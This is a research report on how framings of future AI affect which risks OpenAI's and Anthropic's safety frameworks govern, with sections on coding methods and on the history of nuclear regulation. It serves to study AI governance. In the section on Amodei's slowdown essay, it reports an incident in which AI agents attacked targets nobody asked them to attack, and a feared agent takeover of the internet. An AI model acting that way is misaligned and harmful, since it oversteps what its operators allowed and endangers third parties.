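# How framings of future AI shape which risks are treated as governable

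## What a framing of future AI is and when a risk counts as governable

Rules for advanced AI must partly cover systems that nobody has built yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish safety frameworks, which are company policies on the severe risks of their most capable models, while governments publish national AI strategies and pass laws. All of these texts are based on some picture of what AI will become. People disagree about whether that picture affects which risks get a definition, a measure, a responsible party and a required response, and which are only mentioned.

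OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains an example of each. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists attacks by known methods. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Staff test models against these tiers before release. OpenAI also defines harmful manipulation, which covers election interference and influence operations, but sets no tiers for it. It calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. General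 duties still apply to manipulation, including a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but OpenAI has not stated the point at which manipulation would make it so.

### Pictures of the future and the people who hold them

A *framing* is a way of presenting a subject that selects some of its aspects and so suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, presents persuasion by AI as a problem that largely needs solutions at the level of society. A reader who accepts this will look to legislators and content-labelling standards more than to the company's decision to release a model. A single verb can also frame a subject. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that writing that ChatGPT "says" something encourages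 readers to see the program as an intentional speaker.

A *sociotechnical imaginary* is larger and more settled. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use the science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff's definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe they can reach through science and technology. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling gave an earlier version in a research proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, in which they planned to compare nuclear power and two other technologies across three countries. Their example is public support for the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk, whose stem-cell research many Koreans saw as a route to national economic strength. In one poll after his fraud was exposed, nearly 70 per cent still wanted to give his team a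 second chance if it had the technology. The proposal also claims that imaginaries can shape the design of technologies, direct public spending and justify who is included in the benefits, but this was a claim to investigate, and it needs separate evidence in each case.

A small group usually puts forward a picture of the future before it is widely shared. Hilgartner and colleagues coined the term *vanguard vision* for the version that comes from the people closest to a technology. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applies the term to two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Barkett also treats the essays as building sociotechnical imaginaries, but he analyses only the texts, not how audiences received them, so his evidence fits *vanguard vision*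 better than *sociotechnical imaginary*.

Such a vision can quickly lead to proposed duties. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports on a November 2026 essay in which Amodei called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable ones. He also proposed requiring risk assessments and giving regulators the power to block training or release. These are one company leader's proposals, and no legislature had adopted them when he wrote.

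The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how promises about a technology affect what people do now. Promises attract money, skilled workers and legitimacy, which make them more likely to come true. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research by Bareis and Katzenbach on the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, which describes a "lock-in" in which governments that have invested because of a promise then need the returns. Such a government has a reason to describe risks in ways that do not threaten its investment, but this does not prove that it does so.

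### Four conditions for a governable risk

In this report, a risk is *governable* when the people who write a document name the risk, say how to assess it, assign it to someone, and tie it to a required action. The test covers only how that document treats the risk, so somebody may still be able to govern a risk that fails it, or may govern it under another document.

Cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework meets all four conditions. OpenAI names it as a "Tracked Category", a class of capability for which the company sets thresholds and safeguards. Assessment starts with automated tests, whose results go into a report, and can continue with slower work, such as having experts try to break the system. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI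 must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under these rules, and that it needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. The 2025 text may therefore no longer be current, but it is the text that contains the threshold.

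Persuasion meets only the first condition in the same document. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories in April 2025, explaining that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria. The framework still names persuasion, with a paragraph of explanation, but it contains no threshold, no required test, no named person or group responsible for the risk and no required step if models become much better at it.

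OpenAI still planned to address manipulation and disinformation outside the framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures it would use, which are its Model Spec (a published set of rules for how models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline stating that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that key risk areas were being "downgraded and excluded". Both descriptions are fair as accounts of the framework, but they don't settle whether the measures outside it are weaker. A reader can find that out only by applying the same four conditions to the documents that set out those measures.

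Many risks meet the four conditions only in part. The newer Frontier Governance Framework names and defines manipulation, and OpenAI makes its American and Irish companies responsible for compliance in their respective territories. But the framework lacks a developed method for assessing manipulation. This weakens the required action too, since nobody can say when the rule against deployment would apply. Recording each condition separately is more useful than giving each risk a single yes or no.

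Assessment also varies in depth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and sets out its argument in eight numbered claims, each of which a critic can dispute separately. A sentence that promises further research contains no comparable claims to dispute.

The fourth condition needs the closest reading, because a recommended action can look like a required one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that pairs each capability threshold with two sets of measures, the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. Only the company's own plans can satisfy the condition, and Anthropic offers no guarantee for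 some of them.

### Four ways to narrow what is governed

The simplest way to narrow governance is to leave a risk out. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. The Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for discrimination in hiring.

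A writer can also include a risk but define it so that few cases qualify. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this high threshold so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the second threshold but might not meet the first. Counting by single incident can also miss *accumulative risk*, which is severe harm that builds up through many smaller harms, none of which need come near the threshold.

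Requiring that risks be measurable can exclude some that everyone agrees are severe. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Influence operations are hard to test this way because their effect depends on audiences and on how people spread the material after release. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the tracked categories, on the ground that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It promised further research and consultation with the US government. A demand for measurement can therefore keep both diffuse social harms and one of the oldest catastrophic risks off the list that triggers action.

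Finally, a risk may go to a body without the power to act on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves threat models and judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but company leadership can reject its recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and states that the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions. It also reports that OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can therefore still act on a risk when its advisory body has weak formal powers, but the outcome depends on the people in charge at the time.

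A word search can show that a document omits a risk, but it can't detect a definition that is too demanding, a required test that is impossible or a committee that has no power, because the document still names the risk in those cases.

### Competing claims about which framing narrows most

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, reduces attention to the harms AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue a version of this, writing that people who treat advanced AI as unavoidable and potentially catastrophic shift governance towards speculative long-term risks, favour rule by experts over broader democratic deliberation, and influence where money goes. The argument assumes that officials, funders and journalists have limited time, and that a risk of extinction can make almost anything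 else look minor. As evidence, they compare one text from each of three camps, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute. This comparison can show how the framings differ, but not that an official dropped a present harm after reading about a future one.

Opponents of the distraction hypothesis deny that the amount of attention is fixed. A person can worry about both kinds of harm, and one institution can deal with both, since an inspector allowed to enter a company to look for dangerous capabilities may look for other problems there too. European law gives this view some support. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe the EU's AI Act as a law that focuses on present harms and that critics of futurist narratives helped to inform, yet the Act also covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk",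 the category to which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework responds. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the rules on present harms would have been stronger without competition for attention, and the text of the statute cannot settle that. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, which test the effect on individuals' attention.

A third group argues that people who dismiss future risks as speculation also narrow governance. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level in any category. Less than seventeen months later it placed Astra at that level for cyber capability. If OpenAI had declined to write a threshold for a capability that did not yet exist, it would have had no agreed response ready. One correct forecast does not vindicate every other, and extinction scenarios remain much harder to check. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that some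 members of the present-harm camp describe AI's harms as so deeply embedded in society that reform looks futile, which also discourages people from writing rules.

According to the last position, promises of growth narrow governance most. In the manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, Andreessen asserts that more technology can solve every material problem, and he treats regulation as an obstacle. On that view, the response to any harm is more technology, and nobody needs to be made responsible for the harm. Barkett finds a milder pattern, which he calls "qualified acknowledgment", in the essays by Altman and Amodei. The writer concedes real risks and then fits them into an optimistic story. In terms of the four conditions, such a writer names a risk but goes no further. Amodei's later proposals for legislation complicate this reading, since they include assessments and regulators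 with powers. Close reading of a few texts also cannot show that growth promises narrow governance most, because that would require measuring their effect against that of the other framings.

### Documents that can serve as evidence

Essays and manifestos show a framing most clearly because their writers state openly what future they expect, but they bind nobody. Governments use national strategies to attach money and institutions to a vision, and companies use safety frameworks to set the thresholds at which they commit to act. Laws and official codes create duties that a company cannot drop by editing its own policy. Risk reports and release announcements help check all of these because they contain evidence of what a company did when a model reached a limit.

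Press coverage helps to date a change to a framework, but a headline is a poor substitute for the framework's text. The version matters too. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026, so a claim about what the company "tracks" can be accurate one month and wrong the next.

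## How to read a document for the future it assumes

Readers often disagree about what future a document assumes. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings that range from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can read the essay neutrally, and that people who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership while people who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism.

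A written procedure requires readers to cite the passages behind their conclusions so that others can check those conclusions, though it can't settle whether Amodei deserves trust. The basic technique is *coding*, in which a reader marks each passage of a text with categories from a prepared list.

### Stating the claim and choosing the texts

The researcher starts with a claim that the texts could contradict, such as that the heads of leading AI companies treat the arrival, pace and outcome of powerful AI as beyond human choice. "AI companies present AI as inevitable" is too vague, because it could refer to any of the three. Someone can be sure that powerful AI is coming and still think that governments can delay it or make it safer. The researcher therefore codes arrival, pace and outcome separately, and writes down in advance what would count against the claim about each. For pace, it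 could be a passage describing slower development and who could bring it about.

The next step is to choose texts by a rule, such as every long essay on AI's future that the heads of five named companies published in two years. A researcher needs many texts to say how common a framing is, since two or three famous ones are only enough to describe what it looks like. Bakiner, whose work Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that stakeholder groups framed their concerns differently.

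The texts being compared should also be of the same kind. Barkett compares only essays that chief executives addressed to the general public, because a shareholder letter and a statement to Congress would differ for reasons unrelated to their writers' views of the future.

### Writing a coding sheet and using a second coder

A coding sheet defines each category and gives one example that qualifies and one that doesn't. For "arrival is inevitable", a coder might mark a statement that powerful AI will come regardless of what people decide. The sheet should exclude from this category conditional forecasts ("if current trends continue") and warnings about what will happen unless people act. It should also set the unit of coding, usually a sentence or a paragraph, and give rules for metaphors and for opinions the author reports without endorsing.

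Two people then code the same passages without consulting each other. The percentage on which they agree can mislead, because two coders who answer "no" to almost everything will agree often by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two coders judge whether each of 50 paragraphs presents the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable, with these results:

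| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 paragraphs, with 12 marked "yes" and 28 marked "no" by both, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first coder answers "yes" 36 per cent of the time and the second 32 per cent. By chance alone, both would answer "yes" in 0.36 × 0.32 = 0.115 of cases and "no" in 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.435, so chance agreement is 0.55. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56.

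A kappa of 0.56 is "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. The coders should look at the ten paragraphs they disagreed on, which usually reveal an unclear definition, then revise the sheet and test it on new paragraphs. Rare categories need special care because if each coder answers "yes" only once in 50 paragraphs, and they choose different paragraphs, they agree 96 per cent of the time but kappa falls slightly below zero.

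A perfect kappa shows only that two people applied a rule in the same way. If the rule on the sheet is to mark every warning as a belief in inevitability, they may agree completely and both be wrong. So the last step is to search the texts for passages that contradict the reading and publish them beside the passages that support it.

### Choosing a method

The items on the coding sheet depend on the method. *Frame analysis* is the most practical choice for comparing many documents. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgment and suggest remedies. Amodei (2026) does all four in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says the problem is that AI capabilities are growing faster than the work to make them safe, and he attributes this to AI's increasing role in building new AI and to a commercial race. He calls building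 too fast "reckless" and proposes outside evaluators and agreed limits on the pace of development. Coders can record the same four items for hundreds of texts and count how often each cause or remedy occurs, but the method does little to help them notice what none of the texts mentions.

The political scientist Carol Bacchi's approach, "What's the problem represented to be?", is better suited to finding what a law or policy omits. The researcher works backwards from a proposed remedy to the problem it implies, then asks what that version of the problem assumes, how it came about, what it leaves unquestioned, what effects it has, and how people spread, defend or challenge it. For instance, a proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies implies that the main problem is a lack of outside verification, and leaves open whether companies should build such systems at all. But every document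 omits almost everything, so the researcher needs a separate reason to think that an omission matters. The questions about origins and effects also need evidence from outside the document, such as earlier drafts, interviews or budgets.

*Critical discourse analysis* is slower and suits a handful of texts. The researcher studies vocabulary, grammar and omissions and connects them to the writer's position in society. This can show, for example, that a sentence about progress leaves out who decided to fund that progress, but not that the writer left this out on purpose or that readers were misled.

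An *imaginaries analysis* requires the most evidence. To call a text's vision of the future a sociotechnical imaginary, the researcher has to show that other people share it and that institutions act on it, often over many years.

Finally, coders can classify the technology that a writer describes. In *Strong and weak AI narratives* (2024), Bory, Natale and Katzenbach use "strong" for narratives about future AI that is virtually indistinguishable from humans and "weak" for narratives about how existing AI works and what it leads to. The terms describe the kind of AI, not how persuasive the narrative is. Coders can use the distinction to measure how much of a strategy or speech concerns systems that don't yet exist. It is less useful for cases in between, such as a forecast that next year's software agents will resemble today's but do more damage, so coders need a rule for these. A high share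 of strong narratives also doesn't show that a document neglects present harms. To establish that, coders would need to count the risks its rules cover.

### Four questions about three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev combine discourse analysis with the idea of imaginaries. For their three camps they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which Marc Andreessen speaks for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They put the same four questions to each:

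| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will society look like, and is AI a solution or a threat? | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Technology and markets produce ever-growing abundance | Marginalised communities help to shape technology and can refuse it |
| Who wins and loses, and which values matter? | Those who control AI gain briefly, then all of humanity loses; safety and survival | Entrepreneurs drive progress and markets spread the gains; ambition and efficiency | Power and resources move to people whom technology has harmed; solidarity and reciprocity |
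| How does AI fit into the history of science and technology? | AI takes over discovery from humans | AI multiplies human intelligence and continues human progress | Technology is political, and its value depends on who uses it and how |
| Is the path of AI fixed, or can people change it? | Only an international "off switch" can avert disaster | Free markets and innovation are the only route to prosperity | AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist |

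The answers to the first three questions differ sharply. On the fourth, Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each portrays the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. They conclude this even though Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory and DAIR openly argues against it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument is weak in how it treats warnings that say "unless". A doctor who warns that an infection will kill a patient unless it is treated isn't denying that the patient has a choice. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard, almost any urgent warning with a remedy attached would count as deterministic. The tables and quotations support a narrower finding, that each author recognises very few ways of changing the future. Even this finding is doubtful for DAIR. In discussing the first question, Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves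 write that DAIR doesn't imagine AI as inevitable and considers refusing to build a technology a legitimate choice.

Part of the difficulty is that they set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes the answer to the fourth question. They also report no agreement between independent coders. The texts have different purposes, too. DAIR's is about how to conduct research, including paying participants, whereas MIRI's is an argument about human extinction.

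Oldenburg and Papyshev also don't trace how any of the texts influenced policy. They point to resemblances, such as a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in a 2023 US executive order. They interpret the threshold as a sign that the officials who wrote the order equated computing power with danger, but officials could also have chosen it because computing power is easy to count. They acknowledge that they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else, and suggest interviews to find out.

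### Four operations in two essays

Barkett compares 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei that appeared within weeks of each other. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and has a confident, prophetic style, while Amodei's is about 10,000 words long and is more cautious and scientific. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical operations in both. Their companies compete and have different cultures, so he argues that the similarity comes at least partly from the position they share.

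Barkett calls one of these operations the *self-exemption move*, in which an author rejects the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei explains that he has avoided writing about AI's benefits because he doesn't want to sound like a propagandist or a religious leader. He then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. To distinguish this move from ordinary caution, Barkett asks whether the disclaimer narrows the claims that follow, and he finds that Amodei's doesn't. His evidence that Altman makes the same move is less convincing. He cites a sentence in which Altman concedes that the coming age will bring "extremely high-stakes challenges". That is an admission of risk, and a second coder could reasonably file it under another of Barkett's categories.

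*Teleological naturalization* means presenting a technology as the next stage of history, so that decisions by companies and investors seem to follow from a natural process. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age". Amodei writes that AI will speed up humanity's existing movement towards democracy and Enlightenment values, but qualifies this with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett quotes the line as support for his reading, though a coder searching for passages that contradict that reading would have to include it.

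*Qualified acknowledgment* means conceding risks without giving up the optimistic story, and each essay does it differently. Altman admits that AI will change jobs, then compares people who worry about this to a lamplighter who could not imagine today's prosperity. Amodei concedes more, listing five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical processes and the shortage of data. Barkett argues that this mainly makes the optimistic forecasts look like the result of careful calculation.

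Finally, *implicit indispensability* is the suggestion that the author's company is essential to a good future, made without mentioning its commercial interests. Barkett points to a "we" that sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, the failure to name alternatives, and the presentation of the company's technical work as the answer to problems such as disease. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

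Barkett has no evidence of how readers received the essays, so he describes them as attempts to establish an imaginary and asks readers to treat "stabilization" as the essays' aim. But his argument that such visions narrow the alternatives people can imagine still depends on evidence about readers, which his method doesn't provide.

### A test case: Amodei's call for a slowdown

Barkett writes that the 2024 essays include no futures in which AI develops "at a different pace." He expects this pattern to persist across companies, leaders and communications strategies, because it reflects the position of companies that are at the technical frontier, stress safety and try to influence policy. Amodei's September 2026 essay, which proposes a different pace, is a fair test of that expectation because Anthropic still fitted this description at the time.

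The four questions from Oldenburg and Papyshev help show what Amodei expects. He presents AI as both a solution and a threat. He writes that it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This fear comes from an incident that summer in which agents built by OpenAI attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

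On social order, Amodei assigns most of the work to AI companies, outside evaluators and democratic governments. He writes that society must have a say, but none of his three steps gives the public a specific role. He also wants companies to set voluntary standards while slower legislation proceeds, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei gives two answers to the question about scientific progress. He calls AI potentially the latest in "a long line of technological miracles", which suggests continuity, but he also describes a recent break, in which AI has begun to build its own successors. A coding sheet that allowed only one answer would leave out the other.

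The last question, on determinism, matters most for the test. Amodei writes that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He denies that this means halting progress. However, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, his plan for coordination with China has four levels, the highest being a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* adds that he considers such an agreement "unlikely".

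Barkett's four operations fit the essay unevenly. Amodei comes closest to self-exemption when he remarks that people have accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism", but he doesn't use the remark to disown prediction, and he presents the forecast about the internet as his own worry. The "long line" of miracles shows some teleological naturalization, although he blames a possible race to the bottom on commercial incentives, which people can change. Qualified acknowledgment clearly doesn't fit, because the risks change his recommendation. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 and that recent events changed his mind.

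Indispensability is now explicit. Amodei names Anthropic and OpenAI, discusses commercial pressure and announces that Anthropic will adopt the first step on its own. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that his company's lead is useful because an example of responsible practice has more influence when it comes from the leading company.

The claim that such texts present AI as inevitable is therefore only partly true. Amodei treats the pace of AI as something companies and governments can control, and he expects extra time for safety work to reduce the danger greatly, so he presents neither the pace nor the outcome as inevitable. He does mostly present AI's arrival that way. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers, so in his view someone will build it. But he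 also writes that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and he leaves room for a pause, however unlikely.

A strict reader applying Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard could reach a different verdict. Amodei warns that AI progress, "left unchecked", could outrun human control, and he offers his own plan as the remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this same pattern deterministic in MIRI's text. Under their standard, a demand for a slowdown counts as evidence that a text assumes inevitability, so it is better to code arrival, pace and outcome separately.

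A document can reject inevitability and still leave some of the risks it names without a response. Amodei names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. The evaluators in his plan would check safety practices and whether models behave as intended, but his outline assigns nobody to economic disruption. A slower pace might give workers and governments more time to adapt, but only as a side effect of a plan designed for other risks.

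### How readings go wrong

A researcher who wanted Amodei to sound fatalistic could have picked another essay. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". The essay also called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, so quoting only that phrase would misrepresent him. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and describes AI as advancing "at a lightning pace", which treats slow government as the obstacle. By November he was calling a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" supports the charge that he treats AI progress as inevitable, but "undesirable" weakens it, since nobody needs to argue that an impossible option is also a bad one. To keep the choice of text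 from deciding the result, a researcher needs a rule that includes all of these essays.

Motives are harder to establish than assumptions. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, and that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Every sentence in the September essay is compatible with sincerity, self-interest or both. Evidence about motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents or whether Anthropic keeps a commitment that costs it money. Karpf's stronger argument doesn't depend on motive. He expects evaluators who lack government authority, and who earn far less than the engineers beside them, either to seek jobs at the company or to be outmatched. Researchers can test this by tracking who pays the evaluators and where they work next.

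The most tempting mistake is to use a theory that every text confirms. Barkett counts Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic in 2024 as a sign of implicit indispensability, but the frequent references to Anthropic in 2026 could just as easily count as open self-promotion. The category needs a description of a company essay that would *not* qualify. Critics can also stretch a real pattern too far. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (December 2026) complained that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint fits the opening, which resembles qualified acknowledgment. But Amodei goes on to propose legislation, so his concessions to risk do affect his conclusions.

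Comparison texts are the best protection against this mistake. Barkett acknowledges that he has no comparable negative case, and proposes studying Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI. A researcher could also code essays by companies that don't build frontier models, or promotional writing about an older technology. Barkett cites the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who found a similar rhetoric of transcendence around earlier digital technologies. If an essay about the early internet contained all four operations, they would probably be common in the promotion of new technology generally, and the special position of OpenAI and Anthropic would explain much less.

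## What nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology show

Nobody yet knows which of the risks missing from today's AI frameworks will matter. Older technologies are easier to judge because their rules are decades old, and the risks those rules left out have had time to cause harm or fade. Nuclear power and genetic engineering are the best-documented cases. In both, a fairly small group decided early on what the technology would become and which of its dangers needed rules.

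Hindsight is biased because historians tend to write about controversies and seldom about cases where the rules left out a risk and it never mattered. A reader who knows only the famous cases will conclude that leaving out a risk always ends badly. It also helps to look for risks that the rules did cover and that came to nothing, as happened with one in genetic engineering.

### Nuclear power in two countries

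*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) illustrates sociotechnical imaginaries by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In its account, American officials pictured a technology that might run out of control and presented the state as the responsible regulator that would contain it. South Korean leaders pictured "atoms for development", with reactors as a means of building up the nation. According to *Between Dread and Denial* (Jasanoff, 2019), Americans therefore feared a runaway accident, while South Koreans feared depending on others for energy.

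Jasanoff applies the word "containment" to a series of American laws and court rulings as well as to the steel and concrete around a reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the federal government took on part of the financial risk of an accident, which limited what a plant's owner could owe. Congress later broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed reactors, and moved licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The risk of an accident came to meet all four conditions for a governable risk: the NRC named it, assessed it for individual plants, was responsible for it and could keep a plant closed because of it.

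The NRC treated nuclear waste differently, telling its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would have no significant effect on the environment. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1983 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*. The boards therefore left this risk out of each licensing decision before anyone had built a permanent store. The government later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for one, but after decades of dispute no repository has opened there. Jasanoff and Kim contrast it with a site at Carlsbad, New Mexico, which the Department of Energy planned for military waste without needing to placate the public, and which began operating in March 1999. The comparison suggests that engineering wasn't the only obstacle in Nevada, although the two sites also differed in the kind of waste they were meant to hold.

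South Korea relied mainly on the state's own development programme. President Park Chung Hee's 1972 constitution called for promoting science and technology to benefit the national economy. Compensation for accidents was a much lower priority. In 1975 the cap on liability for a nuclear accident was 3 billion won, or about $6.2 million. By 2001 the government had raised it to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of about $10 billion.

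The two countries also reacted differently to nuclear accidents. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC kept an undamaged reactor on the same site closed while it held hearings, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. South Korean newspapers ran articles on the safety of the country's own plants within days, but serious challenges came later, after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 and after South Koreans won free presidential elections in 1987. In 1988 nuclear safety became a major issue during a National Assembly audit, and the science ministry invited international experts to review two reactors at Yŏnggwang to calm the public. Residents of Anmyŏn Island then protested against a planned waste site, and in 1992 the government set up a foundation to ease people's worries about nuclear facilities. It eventually promised $300 million,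 plus an annual fee, to the region that would take the country's waste. People living near plants and waste sites had little place in the original picture of development, but the state eventually had to persuade and pay them.

It is hard to say how much of this the imaginaries explain. South Korea was a dictatorship for much of the period, and a government that represses its critics can stop reactors from becoming a political issue whether or not people share its vision. Jasanoff and Kim acknowledge that democracy and the end of the Cold War profoundly changed the country's social movements. Their best evidence that people outside the government shared the vision comes from the 1990s, when South Korea joined a project to build reactors in North Korea. Many activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with people who did, welcomed the project because it might reduce tension between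 the two countries.

Some of Jasanoff and Kim's evidence about American fears is weaker. The sociologists Gamson and Modigliani had found that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in media coverage during a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call this observation misleading and cite a Google search that returned about 40,800 images of mushroom clouds. But a web search done three decades later does not show what Americans had in mind when they judged reactors in 1979.

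### Why the NRC could ignore fear of an accident

Three Mile Island had two reactors. TMI-1 was offline for refuelling when TMI-2 failed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep TMI-1 shut until it had decided whether the reactor was safe. The accident released no dangerous radiation, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, but the governor had recommended that pregnant women and small children evacuate, and many residents left home for several days. When the NRC announced its hearings, it invited arguments on whether it should consider psychological harm. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of local residents, replied that a restart would severely damage residents' mental health and the stability of their communities. The NRC decided not to take evidence on these harms, although its members could not agree on a majority opinion.

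PANE went to court under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions, and won in 1982. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the U.S. Court of Appeals reasoned that agencies must consider effects on health and that psychological health is part of health. It told the NRC to determine whether the psychological effects were serious enough to require a new environmental statement.

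The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983). Justice Rehnquist agreed that health includes psychological health, but he read the Act as covering an effect only if it is closely connected to a change in the physical environment, a question he said the lower court had skipped. He traced the harm PANE described from the NRC's permission to restart the plant, to the risk of an accident, to residents' perception of that risk, and finally to their illness. Warm water, fog and low-level radiation from the plant were physical changes, and the NRC had assessed all three. But a risk is "unrealized in the physical world", so the risk and residents' perception of it made the causal chain too long. He added that the gravity of a harm makes no difference if its connection to the physical environment is too weak.

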